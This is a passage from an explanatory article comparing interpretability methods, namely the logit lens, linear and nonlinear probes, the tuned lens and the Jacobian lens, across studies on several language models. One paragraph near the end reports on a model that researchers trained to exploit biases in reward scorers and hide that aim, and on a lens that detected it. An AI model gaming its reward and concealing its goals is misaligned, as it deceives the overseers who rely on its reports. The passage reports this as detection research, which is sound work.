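| Counting things in a text | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Counting letters in a word | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Counting items in a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

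Retraining nine unrelated rows had no effect, and assigning the retrained rows to the wrong digits removed the benefit. The count is therefore still linearly decodable at the last layer, but the original rows were not extracting it. This is nearly the same evidence as a probe provides, because nine rows trained to pick the right digit from the final state are a nine-class linear classifier in the model's own output layer. The repair shows that a better readout exists, but it does not show that the rest of the model was working correctly.

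On the first task, the retrained rows scored 38 percentage points below the probe. Garcia attributes the gap partly to competition from the other 150,000 or so tokens, but that can't explain the 60.7% result, because that test compared only digits. A likelier cause is that the retrained rows were applied to the last layer, where the count is less precise. A regression probe on that layer had an R² of 0.974, and by the calculation above, rounding its predictions would give the right count only about 77% of the time. This doesn't fully explain the gap either, since a nine-way classifier on last-layer states made no errors in a separate check.

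In free generation, where the model can produce any token, the retrained model scored 0%. Its responses began with phrases such as "Let's see, I need to count" and reached no digit within the allowed length. The training had compared digits only with one another, so it did nothing to make a digit more likely than an ordinary word.

Garcia separated these two problems by lengthening the original digit rows without changing their directions. Doubling their length raised accuracy over the whole vocabulary from 0% to about 26.5%, almost exactly the 26.8% the model scored on those prompts when only digits were compared. Lengthening them further did not help. Longer rows let digits outscore other tokens, but choosing the right digit requires different directions. A full-vocabulary logit lens also conflates failing to rank digits above other tokens with failing to rank the right digit above other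 digits.

### Adapting the attention layers

The other main repair changes the attention layers and leaves the unembedding matrix alone. Garcia used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, on the query and value weights of every attention layer. The query weights help determine where a position attends, and the value weights determine what information it collects. After 200 training steps with 7.67 million trainable parameters, the model scored 83.1% in free generation on a mixture of counting, letter counting and addition.

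Since the digit rows stayed the same, the adapted layers must have changed the states that reach them. At the last layer, the median rank of the right digit on counting prompts improved from 55,980 to 1. The relation between the probe's direction at layer 2 and the digit rows changed very little. Garcia concludes that the training changed how the count reaches the output, not how the model encodes it.

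The repair works in attention, but the fault may have been elsewhere. Garcia expected a comparison of different parts of the model to single out the query and value weights, but adapting only the MLPs gave 96.0% accuracy, while adapting the queries and values gave 63.5%. Several parts of the network can learn to deliver the count, so a successful repair only shows where a fix is possible.

Garcia argues that the MLP version succeeds through general capacity and not through better alignment, because the right digit's rank at the last layer was still 3,384. But that rank is the model's own ranking for its next token. A model that ranks the digit so low yet answers correctly 96% of the time is presumably writing something else first and the number a few tokens later. If so, the rank applies to the start of the reply and is weak evidence of how the model produces the number.

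### MMLU and GSM8K

The same methods found no such fault on two standard tests, for opposite reasons. On MMLU's exam questions, the answer letters were already readable. The cosines between the probe's directions and the rows for A to D were 0.31 to 0.48, at least ten times the values for counting. Retraining the letter rows could therefore only do harm, and it reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 70.2% to 55.6%.

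Those cosines correspond to angles of about 61° to 72°, similar to those Park and colleagues found for option labels. Even angles this large indicate substantial alignment in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The probe itself failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with an R² of at most 0.016 on 252 problems with single-digit answers. These problems take several steps, so the model has probably not worked out the answer by the end of the prompt, and there would then be no encoded answer for the output layer to miss. A linear probe could also fail because the answer is encoded nonlinearly, but the result is not evidence of a fault in the lens.

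DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, gave intermediate results. On its single-digit questions, retraining the rows raised accuracy from 20% to 28%, and the probe reached 30%. Garcia's findings therefore apply mainly to quantities that a model can add up while reading the prompt. They don't show that early layers generally contain unread answers to hard questions.

### Translated, unread or overwritten

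A probe that succeeds early while the lens fails can be the start of several different stories. They diverge in the later layers:

| What happens to the early answer | Probe, last layer | Lens, later layers | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers translate it | right | becomes right | right |
| It never reaches the output format | right or wrong | stays wrong | wrong |
| Later layers overwrite it | wrong | may be right, then wrong | wrong |

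The first row is the only case where the lens simply detects the answer at too late a layer. In the second row, it correctly predicts that the model will not give the answer, but misses what the layer encodes.

Qwen3-8B's counting seems to involve both. For counts of 1 to 3, the lens at the final position reached about 73% by layer 30, so the later layers usually translated small numbers. For a count of 12, it never exceeded about 10%. On prompts the model answered correctly, the lens favoured the right number at an average of 15.5 of the 36 layers, compared with 2.4 on prompts it answered incorrectly.

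A tuned lens also fails to recover an answer that never reaches the output, because it is trained to match that output and so tends to reproduce the model's mistakes. Garcia tested a similar method, training a linear map from each layer's state to the last layer's state and then applying the original digit rows. On a test with four possible counts, its accuracy was at chance (25%) at every layer, while probes reached 100%. The map had learned to approximate a final state from which the count cannot be decoded with those rows.

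### Suppression in the last layers

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) explain a similar failure differently in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter appears in a word, with the counts 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

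Linear probes did far better, recovering the count at the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy at most layers. At the final position, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information was not linearly decodable there. The test words did not appear in training, so the probes could not have memorised them. But longer words are more likely to repeat a letter, so word length could account for part of the accuracy.

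To find where the right answer loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after the parts of each layer and measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by 8. The MLP one layer earlier added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the increase. The paper calls these parts negative components and concludes that the last layers suppress a correct answer.

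The gap can widen without suppression. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.10 and the right one 0.05, and the last layer raises these to 0.60 and 0.30 because the model is about to output a number. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30, but both answers have become six times as probable, so their ratio is unchanged. The researchers also computed the gap only on prompts that the models answered wrongly, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end.

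Activation patching offers some independent support. Datta and colleagues copied the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a clean run into an altered one, and this moved the answer further from the right count. But neither method shows that the last layers erase the count from the state. They may leave it there and add a stronger signal for "1". A probe at the last layer can distinguish these two cases, because it would still succeed if the count remained in the state.

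Stronger evidence of overwriting comes from models counting repeated tokens. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes the counting failure as a routing failure. According to Dai and Fan's summary, the count in Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models can be decoded almost exactly until a late MLP overwrites it.

The most direct test is to weaken the suspected layers and see whether the answers improve. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra suppressed late MLPs in two models with about 30 billion parameters. This raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without harming low counts, so those MLPs were making some answers worse. The average states for neighbouring high counts were also three to six times closer together than those for low counts. So even with the harmful layers suppressed, there is less difference between neighbouring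 counts for the output to read as the numbers grow.

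## Word relations in six models: checking what a probe has found

A probe that recovers the right number from an early layer may be reading the count itself or just something correlated with it, such as word position. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's usual colour, and includes a check on what the probes learn. In one model, the probe found capitals at layer 2 that the logit lens missed at every layer. For colours, the lens picked up some information in several models where the probe failed the check. Both results depend heavily on how Nadaf scored the readouts.

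### A vector that sets the task

Nadaf mainly studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt, so after "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" it will usually continue with "Lima". Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry a compact description of the task to the end of such a prompt.

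To extract the function vector, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted each average into prompts with scrambled answers and measured how much it raised the right answer's probability. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the most effective heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten heads were enough. Adding the vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

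The same vector works for every country, so it cannot contain the capital of any one of them. When Todd and colleagues decoded the capitals vector through the model's output layer, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", all the right kind of answer but not tied to a particular question. The vectors also lost their effect in late layers, as one would expect if the vector only sets the task and later layers have to look up the answer.

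### Steering where the lens shows nothing

Nadaf used a simpler method on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each task, Nadaf averaged the final-position state over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over the same 15 questions without examples.

Steering counted as working if adding this difference gave an accuracy above 10% at the best layer and strength. The logit lens counted as working if, at its best layer, it ranked the right token among its top ten on more than 10% of questions. Twelve tasks in six models gave 72 cases:

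| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens works | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the lens to succeed in some cases where steering failed, but steering more often succeeded where the lens failed. One of the largest gaps was for capitals in base Llama, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave the right capital 88% of the time with the best of eight prompt wordings and 66.5% on average. The lens's best top-10 accuracy was 5.6%.

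This gap is weak evidence of a hidden answer, because Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without the vector. On those prompts, base Llama named the capital only 8% of the time. The lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where it reproduces the model's ranking. The lens therefore correctly showed that the model was not about to name the capital. Adding the vector may have caused later layers to look up a capital that the final position would not otherwise have held.

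Nadaf also tried the lens after adding the vector, and in base Llama its accuracy on capitals still never exceeded 0.078. If that test included the last layer, the lens can't be the cause of the low accuracy there. The scoring may explain why steering did better. Steering counted as a success if a capital appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token, and the steered model may often have written a line break or quotation mark first. In the instruction-trained Mistral, adding the colour vector raised the lens's accuracy from 0.012 to as much as 0.918, so there the lens could read the answer once the vector had set the task.

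A tuned lens succeeded in only one of the 14 cases where steering worked and the logit lens failed (Nadaf counts 14 such cases in this test and 10 elsewhere). Nadaf concludes that a mismatch in format does not explain the failures. But this tuned lens could only rescale each coordinate and add a constant, not move information between coordinates. It would therefore have failed on the three-number model, where the answer was in the second coordinate and the lens read the first.

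### Control tasks and selectivity

Nadaf's last readout was a trained probe, which may have learned part of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to label each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech, using the states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have label 12.

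ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising individual words and memorising the label of each. Selectivity is the gap between real and control accuracy:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. The neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

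Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise. The same could happen in a transformer's early layers, where the logit lens does worst and a probe may appear to outperform it most.

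*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because random labels may create a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. A control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly separate the two.

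### Capitals at layer 2

Nadaf's probe was a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units that scored every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf trained it on 80% of the questions for each task and tested it on the rest, keeping all eight wordings of each question in the same set. Nadaf also trained a second probe on the same states with randomly reassigned answers. A probe passed if its top-10 accuracy was at least 0.10 and its selectivity at least 0.05.

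Five of the ten cases where steering worked and the lens failed passed this test. Only two of them bear on early layers, both in base Llama: capitals, where the probe did best at layer 2, and naming an object's category, at layer 6. The other three probes did best at or near the last layer. Capitals and colours in the three base models show how differently the readouts can behave:

| Task and model | Lens, best layer | Probe, real answers | Probe, control | Selectivity |
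|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 0.27 |
| Capitals, Gemma | 0.933 | 0.000 | 0.056 | −0.06 |
| Colours, Llama | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.06 |
| Colours, Gemma | 0.729 | 0.882 | 0.963 | −0.08 |
| Colours, Mistral | 0.600 | 0.868 | 0.941 | −0.07 |

Nadaf takes the first row to show that the link from country to capital is present from the earliest layers, but in a direction the unembedding matrix cannot read, so the lens misses it. The second row casts doubt on what the probe measures. In base Gemma, the probe never found the right capital, although the information was certainly there, since the lens found it 93% of the time.

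This is probably because each country has its own capital. A held-out capital was usually never a correct answer in training, so the probe wasn't trained to rank it highly, except when the capital begins with the same token as one in the training set, as San José and San Salvador may. Much of Llama's 0.396 probably comes from such overlaps. In these cases, a probe could succeed by detecting that a country is Spanish-speaking and predicting "San", even if the layer doesn't encode the capital.

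Measuring selectivity would not detect this shortcut. Reassigning the capitals at random breaks the link between Spanish-speaking countries and "San", so the control probe cannot use it and the real probe appears selective. Like Garcia's shuffled labels, a selectivity test can detect that a probe has memorised its labels, but not that it relies on a correlate of the answer.

There are also statistical reasons for caution. A fifth of Nadaf's 90 countries is only 18, and the 0.396 is the best result from 16 layers. Nadaf describes the control answers both as a shuffle and as a uniform draw from the task's labels. If they were drawn uniformly, common first tokens could be rarer in the control than in the real data, and a probe that had learned only which tokens are common would then have positive selectivity.

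### Colours, where the check has no room to work

For colours, the lens scored 0.729 in base Gemma, 0.600 in base Mistral and 0.388 in the instruction-trained Llama. The probe's accuracy was above 0.8 in all six models, but the control probe scored higher, so Nadaf counted all six probe results as failures.

The answers include only about eight colours, and the probe is scored on its top ten predictions. These can cover nearly all the colours for every object, and so almost always include the right one, even if the layer contains nothing about the object. In base Gemma the control scored 0.963, so a perfect probe would have had a selectivity of 0.037 and still failed the 0.05 threshold. The test could hardly have found the colour even if the layer encoded it, yet Nadaf considers the colour results the strongest evidence that steering can work where no readout finds the answer. Counting only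 the probe's top prediction would have been more informative.

The lens's success on colours has the same weakness. If the lens lists common colour words for every object, it too will often include the right one. Its score shows that some layers favour colour words, but not necessarily that they distinguish the colour of a banana from that of a tomato.

### What a nonlinear probe can compute by itself

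Even a sound result from Nadaf's probe would not show that a linear probe could read the answer. Suppose a question asks whether two cities are in the same country, and each is in either France or Italy. One coordinate of the state, $x$, is 1 if the first city is French and −1 if it is Italian, and $y$ does the same for the second city. A neural network with two hidden units can compute

$$\max(0,\,x+y) + \max(0,\,-x-y)$$

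which is 2 when the cities are in the same country and 0 when they are not. As in the earlier example of matching signs, the answer is not linearly decodable from this state. The probe has made a comparison that the model may make ten layers later, or never.

A nonlinear probe can also learn a simple linear readout, so its success in the five cases that passed is not enough to show Nadaf's conclusion that the information is stored nonlinearly. Nadaf's tuned lens was too restricted to rule out a linear readout, and the study has no ordinary linear probe trained on the same questions, which would show how much the hidden units added.

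The most serious objection to using probes as evidence against the logit lens is that the probe itself may compute the answer. Kongmanee notes that probes often reach high accuracy too easily, particularly on simple classification tasks with high-dimensional states. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves everything about its input. Early layers preserve much of the question, so a probe may find the information needed for an answer there and combine it itself.

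A linear probe is less able to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. But even a probe with high selectivity may have detected a correlate of the answer, such as a country's language, instead of the answer itself.

### The next answer mentioned and the final answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, its state just before it names a candidate answer has to contain whatever is needed to write that name. A probe may detect the upcoming name, which correlates with the model's final choice, and a researcher may mistake it for that choice.

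Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used artificial reasoning puzzles to separate the next candidate a model mentions from its final answer. If the model writes "Bo fails the second rule, so the answer is Cy," then just before "Bo" the next candidate is Bo, but the final answer is Cy. They found 353 puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one but still answered correctly. At the token before that first mention, they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next candidate and one to predict the final answer.

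The probes compared the model's state with a vector for each candidate. For any given candidate, the score was linear in the normalised state, so this was a test of linear decoding. Chance was 0.234 for the next mention and 0.186 for the final answer. The probes' accuracy on held-out puzzles was:

| Layer | Next mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.204 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 0.906 | 0.212 |
| 24 | 0.946 | 0.196 |
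| 28 | 0.966 | 0.204 |
| 32 (last) | 0.966 | 0.221 |

From layer 20 onwards, the probe nearly always identified the candidate the model was about to mention, but it stayed close to chance on the final answer. Similarly, at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.867 on the next mention and 0.240 on the final answer. The probe could read neither target at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-4B, so it found no early answer that a logit lens could have missed.

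The final answer became readable because the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. Someone who tested only the last position could have concluded that the model had settled on its answer, but could not have known how long ago.

The low scores for the final answer could also mean that the probe was not sensitive enough. To check this, Han and colleagues added a vector for the right candidate to the states and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 0.975 with the full vector, 0.317 with a tenth of it and 0.249 with a thirtieth. So the probe could detect quite weak signals of this kind, but the model might still have encoded the answer more weakly or along a different direction.

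The order reversed in another experiment, in which Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU's exam questions with a probe that could combine the states of all the tokens so far. At layer 22, the probe's accuracy exceeded a simple baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next letter mentioned. The final answer was readable before the model had mentioned any option letter. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so it is unclear which caused the reversal.

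The MMLU experiment also offers some evidence that the probe does not work out answers itself. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions independently would be unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes so often. But the probe could still have used hints in the reasoning the model had already written, such as arguments for one option that did not mention its letter.

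In the multiple-choice experiments covered earlier, the prompt usually ends just before the answer letter, so the next letter the model mentions is also its final answer. A probe can show that this letter is decodable at earlier layers than the logit lens detects it, but not whether the decoded signal is a settled choice or only the next word. The logit lens has the same limitation because it uses the model's output layer, which is built to predict the next token.

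### Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

To test whether the model uses what the probe found for capitals, an experimenter could take the layer-2 state for France, move it along the probe's directions towards the state for Japan, and see whether the model answers "Tokyo" instead of "Paris". Function vectors don't test this, because they change the task and not the country. If the answer changed, later layers must be sensitive to those directions, although altering a state artificially can also have effects that the model's normal states don't have.

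A failed steering test may only mean that the probe picked a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed this with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's state along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. An ordinary linear regression probe predicted birth years most accurately on its training data, but intervening along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a probe that penalised large weights, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction they had trained specifically to change the output.

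Their explanation is in the weight that a regression gives to each independent direction of variation in the states:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a real covariance of 1 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0002 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 2, so the probe points mostly along the useless direction. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0002. The choice of penalty can thus decide whether steering works, even when the model does use the information.

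In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation, which removes a signal instead of moving it, to study a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's states into thousands of features, then removed those that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to. This reversed the model's answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. In five repeated tests with feature sets of equal size, the rates were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so the difference persisted but was smaller.

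Ablation may have no effect because the model holds a second copy of the answer or because the probe direction captured only part of the signal. To rule out simple damage to the state, Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False". *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, limited such damage by replacing states with an average over the dataset.

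Patching inserts a real state from elsewhere. Han and colleagues took the layer-20 state from just before one candidate's name and replaced it with the state from just before another's. The model then mentioned the second candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the inserted state came from a random position. The swap copied everything in the state, so we can't tell from it which part mattered.

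The same swap changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. The replaced state may still have held information relevant to the final answer, because the model could attend to the original puzzle and its earlier reasoning and work out the same answer again.

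## Claude Sonnet 4.5: correcting the readout with average derivatives

The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens at each layer using the model's derivatives, which measure how a small change at that layer affects the later output. It needs no labelled examples, unlike a linear probe, which may also learn a correlate of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the middle of that model, it often shows steps towards an answer where the logit lens gives only fragments of words. In roughly the first third of the model, both lenses give mostly noise.

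### From a small change to a ranking of words

Adding a tiny amount to one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ slightly shifts many numbers in the late residual stream. Dividing each shift by the amount added gives a derivative, and the Jacobian matrix collects these derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the effect of the $j$-th number at layer $\ell$ on the $i$-th number in the late residual stream.

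The Jacobian differs between prompts, because later layers treat the same vector differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. A change at position $t$ can also reach later positions through attention, so they averaged over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

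Here $h_{L,t'}$ is the late residual stream. For Sonnet 4.5, they took it from the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. Multiplying a layer's state by this matrix estimates what the state contributes near the output, and the usual output step then turns the result into token scores:

$$\text{J-lens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

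If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that layer $\ell$ and the final layer share a format, and the Jacobian lens replaces that assumption with a measured average of derivatives, $J_\ell$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that the lens reads for one token.

### The corrected direction in the three-number model

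In the three-number model, the answer is in the second coordinate, and the next layer adds it to the first. The Jacobian of that layer is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 at the top of the middle column represents the copying step. Multiplying the unembedding rows by this matrix changes A's row from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) and B's from (−1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0). The direction that separates A from B therefore changes from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0).

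Without normalization, applying the new direction to the early states gives 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 2 = 4.2 when A is right and 2 × 0.1 − 2 × 2 = −3.8 when B is right. The logit lens gives the same scores one layer later. At the early layer, the Jacobian lens is right every time, while the logit lens is right 50% of the time.

If we remove the copying layer, $J$ becomes the identity and the Jacobian lens also scores 50%, while a probe still scores 100%. The Jacobian lens can detect an answer only if later layers usually carry it towards the output. It would probably miss much of what Garcia's probes found in Qwen3-8B, where the count was decodable but often did not reach the digit scores.

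Averaging can also hide an answer that the model uses. Suppose the next layer adds the second coordinate when the question asks which statement is true, and subtracts it when the question asks which is false. If both kinds of question are equally common, the derivatives of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the lens omits the second coordinate even though the model uses it for every question. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the general point that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in the average.

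The same cancellation occurs if the answer depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign and a later layer multiplies them. The derivative with respect to one coordinate is the value of the other, which is positive as often as negative. The Jacobian lens would then fail for the same reason a linear probe does.

### Colour, Mars, red

Gurnee and colleagues number Sonnet 4.5's layers from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through. To answer one of their prompts, the model must identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens's top word is "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

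On this prompt, the logit lens mainly misses the first step, "color". Both lenses show "red" in about the same layers, so the example is weak evidence that the answer itself was present much earlier. A mental arithmetic prompt gives a similar result. Both lenses show "nine" and then the answer, "seven", but only the Jacobian lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before those.

The difference is larger on two unusual inputs, the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and a face drawn with text characters. The Jacobian lens gives a coherent series of concepts for both, while the logit lens gives mostly noise throughout.

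Over a broader set of text, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate concepts between about layers 38 and 58, where the logit lens mostly did not. From about layer 62, the logit lens became useful too, and the two readouts converged. The logit lens can therefore lag the Jacobian lens by up to about a quarter of the model's depth, and the Jacobian lens itself starts working only at about layer 38.

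Some answers do form late. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. The Jacobian lens's top-ranked number was 21 at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. To check this timing without a lens, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for prompts with each of two intermediate values, then added the difference between the averages to the residual stream, one layer at a time.

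Changing the 21 altered the answer at around layer 71, changing the 42 did so at around layer 79, and changing the 49 did so only near the end. A probe might still predict 49 earlier, because the prompt contains all the numbers needed to calculate it. But the model does not seem to have used a finished answer before the last few layers.

### Six sets of hidden steps

For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They applied each lens at one position and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. Their score combines the results for different values of $k$ and equals 1 if the concept always ranks first.

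The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets. Gurnee and colleagues describe the margins in words. *The Jacobian lens*, an undated online tutorial, gives scores for the same six sets on another model:

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens's lead, Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens, other model | Logit lens, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | substantial | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | substantial | 0.638 | 0.242 |
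| Multi-step facts | modest | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | substantial | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | modest | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | substantial | 0.039 | 0.031 |

Both lenses almost always failed on association and poetry in the second model, so their order there means little.

These scores do not show how early a concept becomes readable, because recovering it at layer 90 counts as much as recovering it at layer 40. If a concept stays in the residual stream until the upper layers, the logit lens can recover it there and score as well as a method that recovers it earlier. This may be why the logit lens scored close to the Jacobian lens on multi-step facts in Sonnet 4.5.

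The Jacobian lens's average includes effects on later tokens, which gives it another advantage, unrelated to how a layer stores information. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although that is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens reads a layer as a prediction of the next word, so it may rank "basketball" low even if the layer stores it in a readable form.

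According to Nanda, versions of the Jacobian lens that were restricted to the current position outperformed the logit lens only mildly on the six sets, and the rest of the lead comes from including later positions. If so, correcting the readout mismatch explains only part of the improvement in these scores. Nanda adds that when Gurnee and colleagues inspected the readouts, they still found the restricted version better than the logit lens in earlier layers, a difference that would largely not show up in the scores.

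The Jacobian lens also did better than the logit lens on a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of replies to ordinary questions, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens, while the logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. The Jacobian lens showed neither word in a control model without the hidden aim, so a general preference for these words does not explain the result.

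### Removing and swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses the directions each lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the hidden concept from the state and measured how much the output changed. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

They also swapped one concept for another. If the columns of $V$ are the lens vectors for two concepts, the amounts of each in the state are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also works for matrices that are not square. With $\sigma(c)$ as the same two amounts in reverse order, the new state is

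$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions worked less often in all three models.

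Gurnee and colleagues derived the Jacobian lens from effects on the output, so a strong effect on the output is partly built in. But the built-in effect alone would make the model more likely to output "ant", and the swap instead made it output the number of legs an ant has.

In the median case, swapping the concepts started to work about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers computed a new answer from the swapped concept. If the concept swap had changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector overlapped with the vector for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

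### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens's top word was "red" from layer 38 onward and was never "Mars" at any layer. The tuned lens also recovered fewer hidden concepts than either of the other lenses on the six prompt sets. It recovered almost none on association and poetry, because the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break.

The order reverses when the target is the model's next token. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict that token, was the best of the three at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, with predictions further from the model's own than the logit lens's through most of the network.

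The early "red" doesn't establish that Sonnet 4.5 encoded the answer at layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens predicts what kind of word will come next and then outputs the most likely word of that kind. It could predict that the answer is a colour and output "red" without any information about Mars.

Nanda explains the difference between the two corrections by comparing the tuned lens to a regression. A regression predicts the late state from what the layer contains now, so its estimate includes results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger those later computations.

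For example, let $x$ be 1 when a state contains "Mars" and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose a later layer adds "red" with a strength of 1 whenever $x$ is above 0.5, and the model also carries $x$ forward unchanged:

| Connection from $x$ | Regression slope | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| To "Mars" in the late state | 1 | 1 |
| To "red" in the late state | 1 | 0 |

The derivative for "red" is zero because a tiny change to 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold. The regression converts "Mars" into both "Mars" and "red", while the Jacobian lens returns only "Mars".

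The two slopes would be equal if the states followed a normal distribution and the late state depended on nothing else. This is a case of Stein's lemma:

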